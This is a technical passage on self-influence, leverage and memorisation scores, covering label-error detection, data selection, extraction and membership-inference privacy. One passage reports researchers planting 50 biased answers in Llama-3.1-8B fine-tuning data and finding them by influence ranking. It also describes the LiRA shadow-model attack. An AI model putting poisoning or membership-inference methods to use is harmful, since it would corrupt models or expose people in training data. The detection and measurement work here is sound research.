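| Attention mechanism | First | 61% | 0.59 |
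| Attention mechanism | Last | 42% | 0.29 |

Retraining the same model changed the ranking only moderately. An earlier study of influence on other examples found overlaps of at most 33% and rank correlations below 0.07, so self-influence seems much more stable than influence in general. It was less stable on Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translations from the web, where the top-10% lists from the last layers overlapped by 51%, compared with 65% for TracIn.

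Changing the model is more of a problem. Rankings from the last layers were the most stable between runs but the least stable between architectures. A list of suspicious examples from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to which examples are unusual for a larger one.

An individual score can also change a lot between training runs even when the overall ranking is stable. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all varied substantially with data order. The first image scored high in the run where it came early and much lower in the other. Of the methods they compared, f-INE selected the most consistent sets of examples across several random seeds. Averaging scores over a few runs before deleting any examples is sensible, although it multiplies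 the computation.

### Mistakes by human annotators

A stable ranking can still be wrong about which labels are errors. *Make Every Example Count* shuffled 10% of the labels in Natural Questions and looked for them in the ranking from the last layers. The top 20% of the ranking contained 29% of the shuffled labels, and the top 30% contained 94%. About 15% of the examples in the top fifth therefore had a shuffled label, compared with 65% of those in the next tenth. A 20% cutoff, which worked well on CIFAR-10, would have missed most of the errors. The paper suggests that the original data already contained outliers that were worse for the model than the shuffled labels.

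The result for real mistakes was worse. Experts had reviewed 205 randomly chosen examples from the same dataset, and *Make Every Example Count* checked where the ones they judged wrong ranked. None of the examples with wrong labels were in the top 20%, and most had low or middling scores. Examples with a wrong input, such as an unsuitable passage, were spread almost evenly over the lower 80%. The sample is small, and the researchers counted debatable answers as correct, but a useful detector would rank the errors near the top.

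One plausible reason is that annotators repeat their mistakes, so the wrong labels reinforce one another. Suppose ten training examples have identical inputs and the correct label is 0, but annotators labelled seven of them 1. A least-squares model that can fit these ten examples separately from the rest of the data predicts their average, 0.7. The residual is then 0.3 for the seven wrong labels and −0.7 for the three correct ones, and every leverage is 0.1. The first-order score r²h is 0.009 for each wrong label and 0.049 for each correct one, so someone checking the highest scores first would see the correct labels before the wrong ones. Randomly flipped labels rarely agree like this, so they make an easier test than real errors.

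Finding a group of related bad examples may require knowing what harm they do. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased answers about a politician to a set of instructions and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They ranked the training examples by influence on ten test questions about that politician rather than by self-influence. The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased answers, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. This approach works only if someone suspects which topic to ask about.

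### Removing high scorers

The practical test of a data-cleaning method is whether the model improves when retrained without the flagged examples. Li and colleagues ran a removal test on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy didn't consistently fall, but this result is hard to interpret. They attribute it to outliers and wrong labels among the removed images but don't report what those images looked like. A correctly labelled image could also make little difference to average accuracy if it is unusual along a direction few test images share.

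*Make Every Example Count* gives clearer evidence because it removed high-scoring examples from several datasets and tested each model on data from the same source, a different source, or both. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and F1 measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer. Higher is better for every figure.

| Training data | Test data | Share of training data kept | All data | After filtering |
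|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | News translations | 10% | 21.36 BLEU | 30.45 BLEU |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95% | 20.55 F1 | 23.52 F1 |
| Wikipedia Toxicity | Civil Comments | 90% | 95.28% accuracy | 95.42% accuracy |
| Wikipedia Toxicity | Same source | 95% | 92.61% accuracy | 93.15% accuracy |
| Natural Questions | Same source | 90% | 63.97 F1 | 63.06 F1 |
| TriviaQA | Same source | 98% | 80.17 F1 | 79.72 F1 |

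Filtering helped most when the test data came from a different source than the training data. For the two question-answering datasets, it made the model slightly worse on test data from the same source, and removing 10% of TriviaQA instead of 2% lowered F1 further, to 76.96. The paper's explanation is that test data from the same source contain the same systematic errors, so a model that learns those errors scores better than it should.

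These results probably overstate how well the method works. The paper reports the best outcome among scores from the first layers, the last layers and all layers, and it gives no results for removing the same number of examples at random. The large gain on Paracrawl also depended on extra information, because the model that produced the self-influence scores had trained on a cleaner set of translations. A high score there meant that a sentence pair looked unusual compared with good data, rather than with the rest of a noisy web crawl.

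The researchers got better results when they used the scores to choose what to train on next than when they deleted the highest-scoring examples. They divided the data into equal groups by self-influence, and throughout training an algorithm chose which group to draw the next examples from, preferring groups that were helping the model improve. On Paracrawl this raised BLEU to 31.38. On Wikipedia Toxicity, F1 was 70.56, compared with 67.37 for all the data and 67.22 after filtering. There the algorithm kept drawing heavily on the group with the highest scores, so some of those examples were evidently useful.

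*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* includes the comparison with loss that the other experiments lack, but for examples flagged by its own audit rather than for self-influence. In each of 11 settings with noisy labels, it retrained a vision transformer after removing either the flagged examples, the same number of examples with the highest loss, or the examples selected by confident learning. All three methods improved on the original model in every setting. The audit did better than highest loss in 10 of the 11 settings and about as well as confident learning, which needed four extra training runs.

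### Keeping high scorers

When examples have no labels that could be wrong, a high score can be a reason to keep an example. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* selects web documents this way. It represents each document by an embedding z, a vector that summarises its content, and prefers the documents that add the most volume, measured by the determinant.

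The link between leverage and volume follows from whitening. Let A be the matrix Q for the documents selected so far, and let u = A⁻¹ᐟ²z be the candidate after whitening. Then

A + zzᵀ = A¹ᐟ²(I + uuᵀ)A¹ᐟ²,

and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det(A + zzᵀ) = det(A) det(I + uuᵀ). The matrix I + uuᵀ stretches vectors along u by a factor of 1 + ‖u‖² and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. Its determinant is therefore 1 + ‖u‖², and since ‖u‖² = zᵀA⁻¹z,

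det(A + zzᵀ) = det(A)(1 + zᵀA⁻¹z).

The candidate with the highest leverage score is the one that increases the determinant most. (The formula exaggerates the size of the increase. A is an average over n documents, but zzᵀ enters at full weight, as if the candidate counted as much as all n together. Adding the document to the sum instead multiplies the determinant by 1 + SI(z)/n. With a score of 9 and 1,000 documents, that is an increase of 0.9%, not a tenfold one, but the order of the candidates is the same.)

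The method works through the corpus in batches of 1,024 documents. It starts each batch with a few random picks. It then scores the remaining documents against everything selected so far, adds the highest scorers and updates the matrix, repeating these steps until it has selected 40% or 50% of the batch. The updates matter because two near-identical documents can both start with high scores, and choosing one lowers the score of the other. Adding more documents between updates did not consistently change the results, which the paper attributes to the random order of the corpus.

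To test the selection, the researchers trained language models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. At a 50% selection rate, leverage sampling reached an average accuracy of 48.17% on seven language tasks. The paper highlights a gain of 1.31 percentage points, which is over DSIR, the weakest method compared. The gain was 0.51 points over random selection and 0.34 over DiSF, an earlier method that also aims for diversity. At a 40% rate, leverage sampling beat random selection by 1.25 points and DiSF by 0.56. It took 3 hours to select from one web crawl, compared with 217 for DiSF, because it scores every candidate with the same matrix.

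The more informative comparison is with DCLM-fastText, a quality-filtering classifier that favours text resembling instructions and answers to questions. The table shows results for web text alone and for a mixture of 70% web text and 30% code. Bits per byte measures how badly the model predicts code, so lower is better.

| Web text | Language tasks, web only | Bits per byte on code, web only | Language tasks, with code | Bits per byte on code, with code |
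|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.66% | 2.73 | 49.28% | 0.645 |
| Leverage sampling, top 40% | 48.91% | 2.56 | 49.90% | 0.625 |
| Quality filter, top 40% | 50.21% | 2.67 | 51.53% | 0.637 |

The quality filter did better on the language tasks and worse on code. Its examples of good writing contain little code, so it probably discards many pages with programs on them, while leverage sampling keeps them because they are unlike most of the web. But leverage sampling doesn't separate good unusual pages from bad ones, such as garbled text. Before applying it, the researchers used simple rules to remove duplicates and some poor pages. When the web text came from the quality filter, choosing the code by leverage instead of at random lowered bits per byte from 0.663 to 0.637.

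### What to check before deleting or keeping an example

As in linear regression, leverage and the leave-one-out residual together show whether an example scores highly because of its features or its label. An unusual example that agrees with the other data is usually worth keeping. A typical example with a large leave-one-out residual probably has a wrong label, because many similar examples contradict it. If both leverage and the residual are high, there are too few similar examples to tell whether the label is wrong, so someone has to look at the example or go back to its source.

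For a neural network, predictions from a model that didn't train on the example can replace the leave-one-out residual. None of these checks would catch a mistake that most similar examples share.

Whether to delete an example also depends on where the model will be used. A rare kind of question is worth keeping if users will ask it, even if it doesn't improve average accuracy on the current test set. The effect of a deletion should therefore be measured on trusted data that resemble the intended use. It should also be compared with the effects of deleting the same number of examples at random and by highest loss, because otherwise it's impossible to tell whether self-influence contributed anything.

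Correcting a wrong label is often better than deleting the example, since the input may be perfectly good. Zhu and Cangelosi propose doing this without retraining, by taking one step that removes the old example z and adds the corrected one z̃. From the influence function, the step should be

θ_new = θ + (1/n)H⁻¹(∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z̃)).

Their printed formula reverses the two gradients, which would push the model further towards the wrong label. They don't test this correction step or their similar deletion step. If the network has already learned the wrong label, ∇ℓ(z) is close to zero, so the deletion step would leave the model almost unchanged. The correction step would still have an effect, because the gradient for the corrected label is large.

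## Memorised examples and the test of retraining

A network can fit a mislabelled example so closely that the example's gradient looks ordinary by the end of training. Retraining without the example would still reveal the error, because nothing else in the data supports that label. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) bases a memorisation score on the difference between training with and without an example, and researchers now use this score to judge measures that take less computation.

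### The memorisation score

For training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

memᵢ = P(a model trained with i predicts yᵢ) − P(a model trained without i predicts yᵢ).

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose an image of a frog is labelled "truck". If 98% of networks trained with that image classify it as a truck, and 1% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.97. For a typical frog with the right label, the two figures might be 100% and 99%, which gives a score of 0.01.

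Most large networks classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so the first probability is usually close to 1. The score is then roughly the error rate on the example of models trained without it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score therefore measures generalisation. It found a correlation of only 0.08 between the score and how accurately a network learned labels randomly assigned to CIFAR-100 images. The objection is fair if "memorisation" means the capacity to store arbitrary facts, but Feldman and Zhang's score measures something narrower: whether the model needed to train on the example to get its label right.

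Estimating the score directly would take millions of training runs. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 runs without each example, or 5 million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead reuse every model for every example:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Record which of all the training examples the model classifies correctly.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times (2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image dataset).
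4. For each example, subtract the accuracy of the models that didn't train on it from the accuracy of those that did.

With 4,000 models, about 2,800 include any given example and 1,200 don't, so their error bound puts the standard error at no more than about 0.035. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) used 250 models trained on random halves in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, for which the same bound gives 0.13. The 4,000-model estimate also applies to a smaller training set than the real one. If a rare image has one close relative in the data, that relative is missing from 30% of the subsets, which can push the score above its true leave-one-out value.

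*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the same idea to text, comparing how well models predict a passage with and without it in their training data. It trained 400 models and found that 192 of them gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.992, although the overlap between the two sets raises the correlation. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models, one trained on the passage and one not, gives an unbiased estimate when each passage has an even chance of inclusion. But that estimate is only correct on average, and one pair can't separate the effect of the passage from chance differences between two training runs.

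### Rare examples

Using a ResNet-50, Feldman and Zhang found scores above 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images (36%). The handwritten digits of MNIST, which vary much less, had far fewer scores that high. The highest-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the memorised images still lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

Feldman had offered an explanation for memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many datasets have a long tail of rare subgroups, some with only one training example. A learning algorithm can't distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one, since in both cases nothing else in the data supports the label. To do well on the rare subgroups, it has to memorise both.

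To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that noticeably raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on just one training image. Removing the 964 training images in the pairs cut test accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all the loss fell on the test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Some of this benefit is an artefact, because the strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those pairs the two images looked very similar without coming from the same set of photographs.

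*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studied networks that add up digits in images, where the digit 9 was rare. It used 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data, to measure how much including an example in training lowered the loss on that example. For examples containing a 9, the average reduction was 2.41, but the standard deviation was 7.54 and the maximum was 80.38, so a few examples account for much of the average.

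An example's score depends on what else the network learns. Kozal and colleagues computed scores for the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 and found that they were higher when the network learned all 100 classes than when it learned only those ten.

### Leverage and the leave-one-out error

In linear regression, the counterpart of the memorisation score is how far the fitted value moves towards the observed value when the point joins the training set. From the deletion formulas, this is

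hr/(1 − h) = h × (leave-one-out residual).

Leverage is therefore the fraction of the leave-one-out error that training on the point removes. It doesn't measure the size of that error. Wood beams 1 and 3, for example, have almost the same leverage, but the other beams predict beam 3 well, so training on it involves little memorisation.

When a model has more parameters than examples and every leverage is 1, it fits every training example exactly. The counterpart of an example's memorisation score is then its leave-one-out residual. Similarly, for a network that fits all its training data, an example's memorisation score is the error rate on that example when the network is trained without it.

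Influence functions underestimate the effect of removing a high-leverage point. Dorseuil and colleagues also consider a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss on the other n − 1 points. In linear regression, this step gives the exact coefficients for a fit without the point. But their formula for the rise in the point's own loss assumes that loss changes linearly over the step, so it also underestimates the rise. For beam 4, the formula gives 57% of the exact rise, compared with 22% for the influence function. Both percentages go to zero as the leverage approaches 1.

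An early study of language tasks used influence functions as the memorisation score itself. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, estimated how much the probability P of an example's label would fall if the example had less weight in training. Their formula is −∇PᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy loss, ∇P = −Pg, so the formula equals

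P × gᵀH⁻¹g,

the loss-gradient score multiplied by the probability of the label. The extra factor makes sense for memorisation. If a network never learned a wrong label, the example has a large loss gradient, but the network hasn't memorised it.

Zheng and Jiang applied this to a small BERT model on sentiment, inference and topic classification. Among negative film reviews, the top tenth by score contained 36% positive phrases on average, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. On all three tasks, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. So their score also picks out unusual examples that matter for test accuracy, but two scores can both do this and still differ on individual examples.

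### What influence functions estimate in a network

For neural networks, even a perfectly computed influence function can miss the leave-one-out change. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts:

1. Retraining normally starts from fresh weights, but an influence function describes what happens nearby when training continues from the finished ones. A network has many solutions, so the two can end in different places.
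2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, which real retraining doesn't have.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training would change the network even if nobody removed anything.
4. The influence function treats the network and its loss as simpler than they are, using a straight-line approximation to the outputs.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

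They measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs, on tasks including image classification and language modelling. The first three parts dominated, and a better solver wouldn't fix them because they aren't numerical errors.

What influence functions estimate instead, according to Bae and colleagues, is a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let θₛ be the trained weights. The response to removing example i is the θ that minimises

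(1/n) Σⱼ D(f(xⱼ; θ), f(xⱼ; θₛ)) − (1/n) ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training data. For the loss r²/2, D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. The solution is the ordinary leave-one-out fit in linear regression without damping, but generally not in a network.

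Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with all three kinds of change. For logistic regression, the correlation with real retraining was 0.999. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, they measured the change in test loss after removing a training image, and the table shows the results.

| Network | Retrained from fresh weights | Retrained from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
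| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is impressive, but the first two are noisier than they look. Each experiment removed only 20 images, and with 20 pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 in size to differ significantly from zero. The table also covers only loss on test images, so it doesn't show whether self-influence is easier to detect against the noise of retraining. It may be, because a training example usually affects its own loss much more than the loss on other examples.

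The response function suggests reading a high self-influence score instead as an estimate of how much the network's output at one point could change while its outputs at the other training points stay nearly the same. This is a sensible measure of how isolated an example is, and Bae and colleagues argue that it is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. But the estimate starts from the trained weights, so for a wrong label that the network has already learned, the response is close to zero even though the memorisation score can be close to 1.

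Part of the mismatch may lie in the way researchers test influence functions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and examines how removing an example changes that distribution. It proves that influence functions approximate this change under certain assumptions, but doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. On this view, comparing an estimate with one retrained network is a poor test, and comparing it with the memorisation score, which averages over many networks, is a better one. An average can still hide a change in how much the models vary. In a small regression example, removing one point shifted the mean prediction at a test input only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

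### Correlations with memorisation

Few studies have compared self-influence with memorisation directly, and their results are weak. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) compared TracIn self-influence with how strongly a network memorised a feature that appeared in only one training image. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the correlation was 0.43 over 30 images, the 15 with the highest self-influence and the 15 with the lowest. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.68, and choosing only the extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The paper found no strong correlation for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Many images with low self-influence had strongly memorised features.

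This concerns a detail of the input, whereas Feldman and Zhang's score concerns the label. It still raises a privacy concern, because a network can classify an image easily from features the image shares with others while also learning something unique to it.

The largest recent comparison tests several scores that need only one trained model, though not self-influence. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images until it classified every one correctly. They then compared each score with Feldman and Zhang's published estimates.

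| Score from one trained network | Rank correlation with memorisation | Share of the 500 most memorised images found |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 3.8% |
| Margin between classes | −0.66 | 3.6% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| Magnitude potential ratio | −0.76 | 17.6% |

Picking 500 images at random would find 1% of the most memorised images. The first three scores order the dataset moderately well but miss nearly all of them. This may be partly because the memorisation score can't exceed 1, which could leave only very small differences between the images at the top.

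The magnitude potential ratio measures how well the other images of the same class cover an image in the network's output space, relative to how well the whole dataset covers it. (The figures are for the best of five settings.) The coverage of a training point by the others is 1 − (K⁻¹1)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where K now holds similarities between points and 1 is a vector of ones. This is the leave-one-out prediction of kernel regression when every label is 1, so the score that did best is the one based on predictions from the other examples.

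Two more substitutes have had some success. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures how sharply the loss curves as the input image changes, and reports cosine similarities with the memorisation score of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures aren't comparable with the correlations above, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages. Two unrelated sets of mostly positive scores can therefore have a high cosine similarity. Kozal and colleagues record the training step after which the network always classifies an example correctly. Examples learned late tend to have higher memorisation scores.

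Looking for memorisation in the last layer alone is also risky. Feldman and Zhang tried to speed up their method by training the earlier layers once on all the data and retraining only the last layer on each subset. The number of CIFAR-100 images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image and placed the memorised ones near others of their class, so leaving an image out of the last step made little difference. The experiment doesn't test rankings by last-layer self-influence, but those scores also rely on features learned from all the data.

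Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, show that someone who supplies data can manipulate memorisation scores with specially crafted inputs.

### Near-duplicates

Retraining correctly measures what one example contributes, but for repeated text that can be the wrong thing to measure. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, which they trained further on question-answer pairs from Natural Questions. They used 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five versions each, one with the original answer and four that each had one randomly chosen token replaced.

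They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records. They calculated a record's self-influence, without gradients or approximations, as its average loss under the models that didn't train on it minus its average loss under those that did. To test extraction, they gave a model the question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a similarity measure from machine translation.

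| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence, by retraining | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU of the model's answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, yet the model's answers to them matched the true answers five times as closely, as measured by BLEU. Meeus and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same dataset, so the records with near-duplicates probably didn't just have easier answers. But BLEU scores varied widely within that group (standard deviation 0.313), so the model reproduced some answers much better than others.

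We expect the lower self-influence from the bound on repeated rows, which limits the leverage of each of k identical points to 1/k. In this experiment, k varied between models because each of a record's four variants was in the training half with probability one half. Across the models trained on the record itself, the average of 1/k is 0.39. The measured ratio is close to this, at 0.495/1.410 = 0.35, but partly by luck, because the variants weren't identical and a change in loss isn't a leverage. Duplicates also lower the other factor in memorisation, the leave-one-out error, because the model can still learn the answer from the remaining copies.

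In ridge regression, a text's self-influence can fall while the model reproduces that text better. Suppose a text's feature vector is perpendicular to all the others, its squared length is half the total penalty nλ, and its label is 1. A model trained without the text predicts 0 for it.

| Copies in the training set | Leverage of each copy | Fitted value | Change when one copy is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
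| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

With five copies, the model's prediction gets 71% of the way from zero to the label, and removing any one copy barely changes it. Each copy has a leverage of only 0.14 when examined alone, but their combined leverage is 0.71, and removing all five would return the prediction to zero.

A low self-influence score therefore doesn't show that a text is safe from extraction. It may mean that the model never learned the text, or that it learned the text from several places. In the second case, deleting that copy and retraining wouldn't help. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* makes this point about deletion requests in general, since a model retrained without an example still learns from similar ones.

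The influences of other records can distinguish a unique record from one with near-duplicates. A unique record's influence on itself was on average nine times the next-largest influence on it, while a record with near-duplicates was influenced almost as much by other records as by itself. Meeus and colleagues used this difference to search CIFAR-10 for near-duplicates, training 1,000 networks on subsets of 20,000 images. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one whose self-influence was closest to another image's influence on it had a self-influence of 0.6680, compared with 0.6681 from the other image, which was a near-duplicate. This method requires the influence of every record on every other, so for large datasets it is more practical to search for similar texts first and then score each group as a whole.

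For extraction tests, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a text as part of the training data if a near-duplicate of it was there, which fits the GPT-Neo results better than a definition based on exact copies. They also insist on a comparison with similar text that the model never saw, because a model can complete predictable text without having memorised it. On Wikipedia, the language model OLMo 2 32B completed unseen passages word for word about 24% as often as training passages when the completion was only ten tokens long.

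A text may also be memorised even if attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could give a 50-token passage from a book a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ and still exceed the probabilities they measured for comparable unseen text. Nobody could sample often enough to see such a passage appear, but its probability is too high to explain without memorisation.

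## Leverage and the privacy of single examples

A person whose record strongly shapes a model's prediction may be easy to identify as part of its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a rare disease, finding out that a person's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease.

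The attack works because models usually fit the records they trained on better than other records. The standard version is LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It has four steps:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random subsets of similar data, so that some train on the record and others don't.
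2. Measure how confidently each shadow model predicts the record's label. Fit one normal distribution to the results from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
3. Query the target model and calculate how likely its answer is under each distribution.
4. Guess "member" if the ratio of the two likelihoods exceeds a threshold.

### Why averages hide the most exposed people

An attack that identifies 1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right 50.5% of the time, so it looks harmless if judged by accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged, and reporting the share of members the attack detects at that rate.

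That share is still an average over people. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the detection rate averaged 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1% but reached 99.9% for some records. Jälkö and colleagues also show that the usual way of averaging gives different people different false positive rates, because it applies one threshold to everyone's scores.

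Measuring each person's exposure directly takes hundreds of shadow models. Computing leverage takes only one fitted model, so leverage would be a convenient substitute if it predicted exposure.

### A theorem for linear regression

In February 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues published a paper on this question with the Generalized Leverage Score in its title, and they had revised it heavily by November. The first version contains a theorem for linear regression with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The theorem compares the residual for the training label with the residual for a fresh label drawn at the same input.

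Both variances follow from the hat matrix. Let εⱼ be the noise in label j. The true regression function cancels, so the training residual is

rᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)εᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼεⱼ.

Its variance is σ²[(1 − hᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼ²]. The identity hᵢ = hᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼ² turns the sum into hᵢ − hᵢ², which leaves

Var(training residual) = σ²(1 − hᵢ).

A fresh label has its own noise ε′, independent of the fit, so its residual is ε′ − Σⱼ hᵢⱼεⱼ. The sum now includes j = i, and the squares of its coefficients add up to hᵢ. Therefore

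Var(fresh residual) = σ²(1 + hᵢ).

With one output, the attacker has to tell apart two normal distributions that both have mean zero. The likelihood ratio depends only on the size of the residual, so the best test guesses "member" when the residual is small. For a false positive rate α, let z be the number that a standard normal variable stays within, in absolute value, with probability α. The threshold is then zσ√(1 + h), and the test detects a member with probability

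2Φ(z√((1 + h)/(1 − h))) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The noise variance has cancelled, so leverage alone fixes the trade-off between the two kinds of error. At a 5% false positive rate, z is 0.063, and the test detects about 5.5% of members at h = 0.1, 8.6% at h = 0.5 and 21.5% at h = 0.9. Random guessing would detect 5%.

### When the point is really absent

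In the theorem's non-member case, the point's input and original label stay in the training set and only the label under test is new, so this isn't the case that matters for privacy. In the hospital example, the patient's record is in the data either way, and the attacker is only trying to learn which of two measurements the hospital used.

If the point were absent, the prediction at its input would come from the other n − 1 points and have variance σ²h/(1 − h). Adding the noise in the label gives a residual variance of

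σ² + σ²h/(1 − h) = σ²/(1 − h).

The ratio of the two standard deviations is now 1/(1 − h) instead of √((1 + h)/(1 − h)). The ratios almost agree at low leverage, but at h = 0.9 they are 10 and 4.4, and the detection rate rises from 21.5% to 46.9%. The theorem therefore understates the exposure of the high-leverage points it is meant to identify.

Both calculations also average over the noise in the label, whereas a real attacker asks about a particular person with a particular label. The November version of the paper corrects both problems by holding the point's input and label constant and by removing the point entirely in the non-member case.

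Let ε be the difference between the label and its expected value under the true model. With the other inputs held fixed, the residual without the point has mean ε and variance σ²h/(1 − h). Training on the point multiplies the residual by 1 − h, so the mean becomes (1 − h)ε and the variance becomes σ²h(1 − h). The attacker can now use the difference in means as well as the difference in spread. The table gives the best test's detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, and its last column assumes the attacker knows ε.

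| Leverage | Point stays in training, fresh label tested | Point absent, average over labels | Point absent, label 3σ from its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 10.0% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 21.5% | 46.9% | 65% |

A point with leverage 0.1 and an unusual label is about as exposed as a point with leverage 0.9 is under the original theorem. The label matters even more at stricter false positive rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and leverage 0.5, the averaged calculation gives a detection rate of 0.2%, but the rate is above 99.9% for a label 10σ from its expected value, such as a data-entry error. Leverage alone therefore can't account for the extreme cases in Aerni and colleagues' experiment.

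The revised paper also derives how much the squared residual rises, on average, when the point is left out. For Gaussian inputs, the leading term is 2ε²h̄/(n − p), where h̄ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input. Like the loss-gradient score, this term is a product of label error and distance.

### Earlier results on leverage and privacy

The same combination appeared nine years earlier in work on differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Here ε is the privacy loss, not a label error. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) calculates this loss for one person in one dataset instead of the worst case over all people and datasets. In linear regression, the change in the fit that determines the loss is proportional to the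 leave-one-out prediction error times the square root of the person's leverage.

*Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) restates an explicit bound on the privacy loss from releasing one random draw of the coefficients from their Bayesian posterior. For δ = 0.00001 and a person whose leverage relative to the other data, h/(1 − h), is 0.01, the bound is about 0.41 if the other data predict the person's label to within one noise standard deviation. This limits the change in probabilities to a factor of 1.5. If the prediction is off by three standard deviations, the bound is about 1.15 and the factor is 3.2.

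Without labels, distance can determine exposure by itself. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, study an attacker who sees only the average of n records with d independent features. Their non-member is truly absent. When n and d are both large, the best attack detects a member with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √m),

where m is the record's squared Mahalanobis distance from the population mean, divided by n. An average record has m = d/n. With 1,000 records and 5,000 features, m is 5, and the attack detects an average member 72% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. Computing the average from a random half of the records halves m and lowers the rate to 47%. Adding noise to the average also reduces m, because it increases the variance against which the distance is measured.

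### The Generalized Leverage Score on CIFAR-10

In the first version of their paper, Dorseuil and colleagues tested the Generalized Leverage Score, the derivative of a model's output with respect to its own training label, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 target models and 200 shadow models for LiRA, and used 128 fixed training images to compare scores across the target models.

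| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Last-layer leverage score with LiRA score | 0.50 |
| Full-network leverage score with LiRA score | 0.51 |
| Leverage score with the gap between mean member and non-member scores | about 0.06 |

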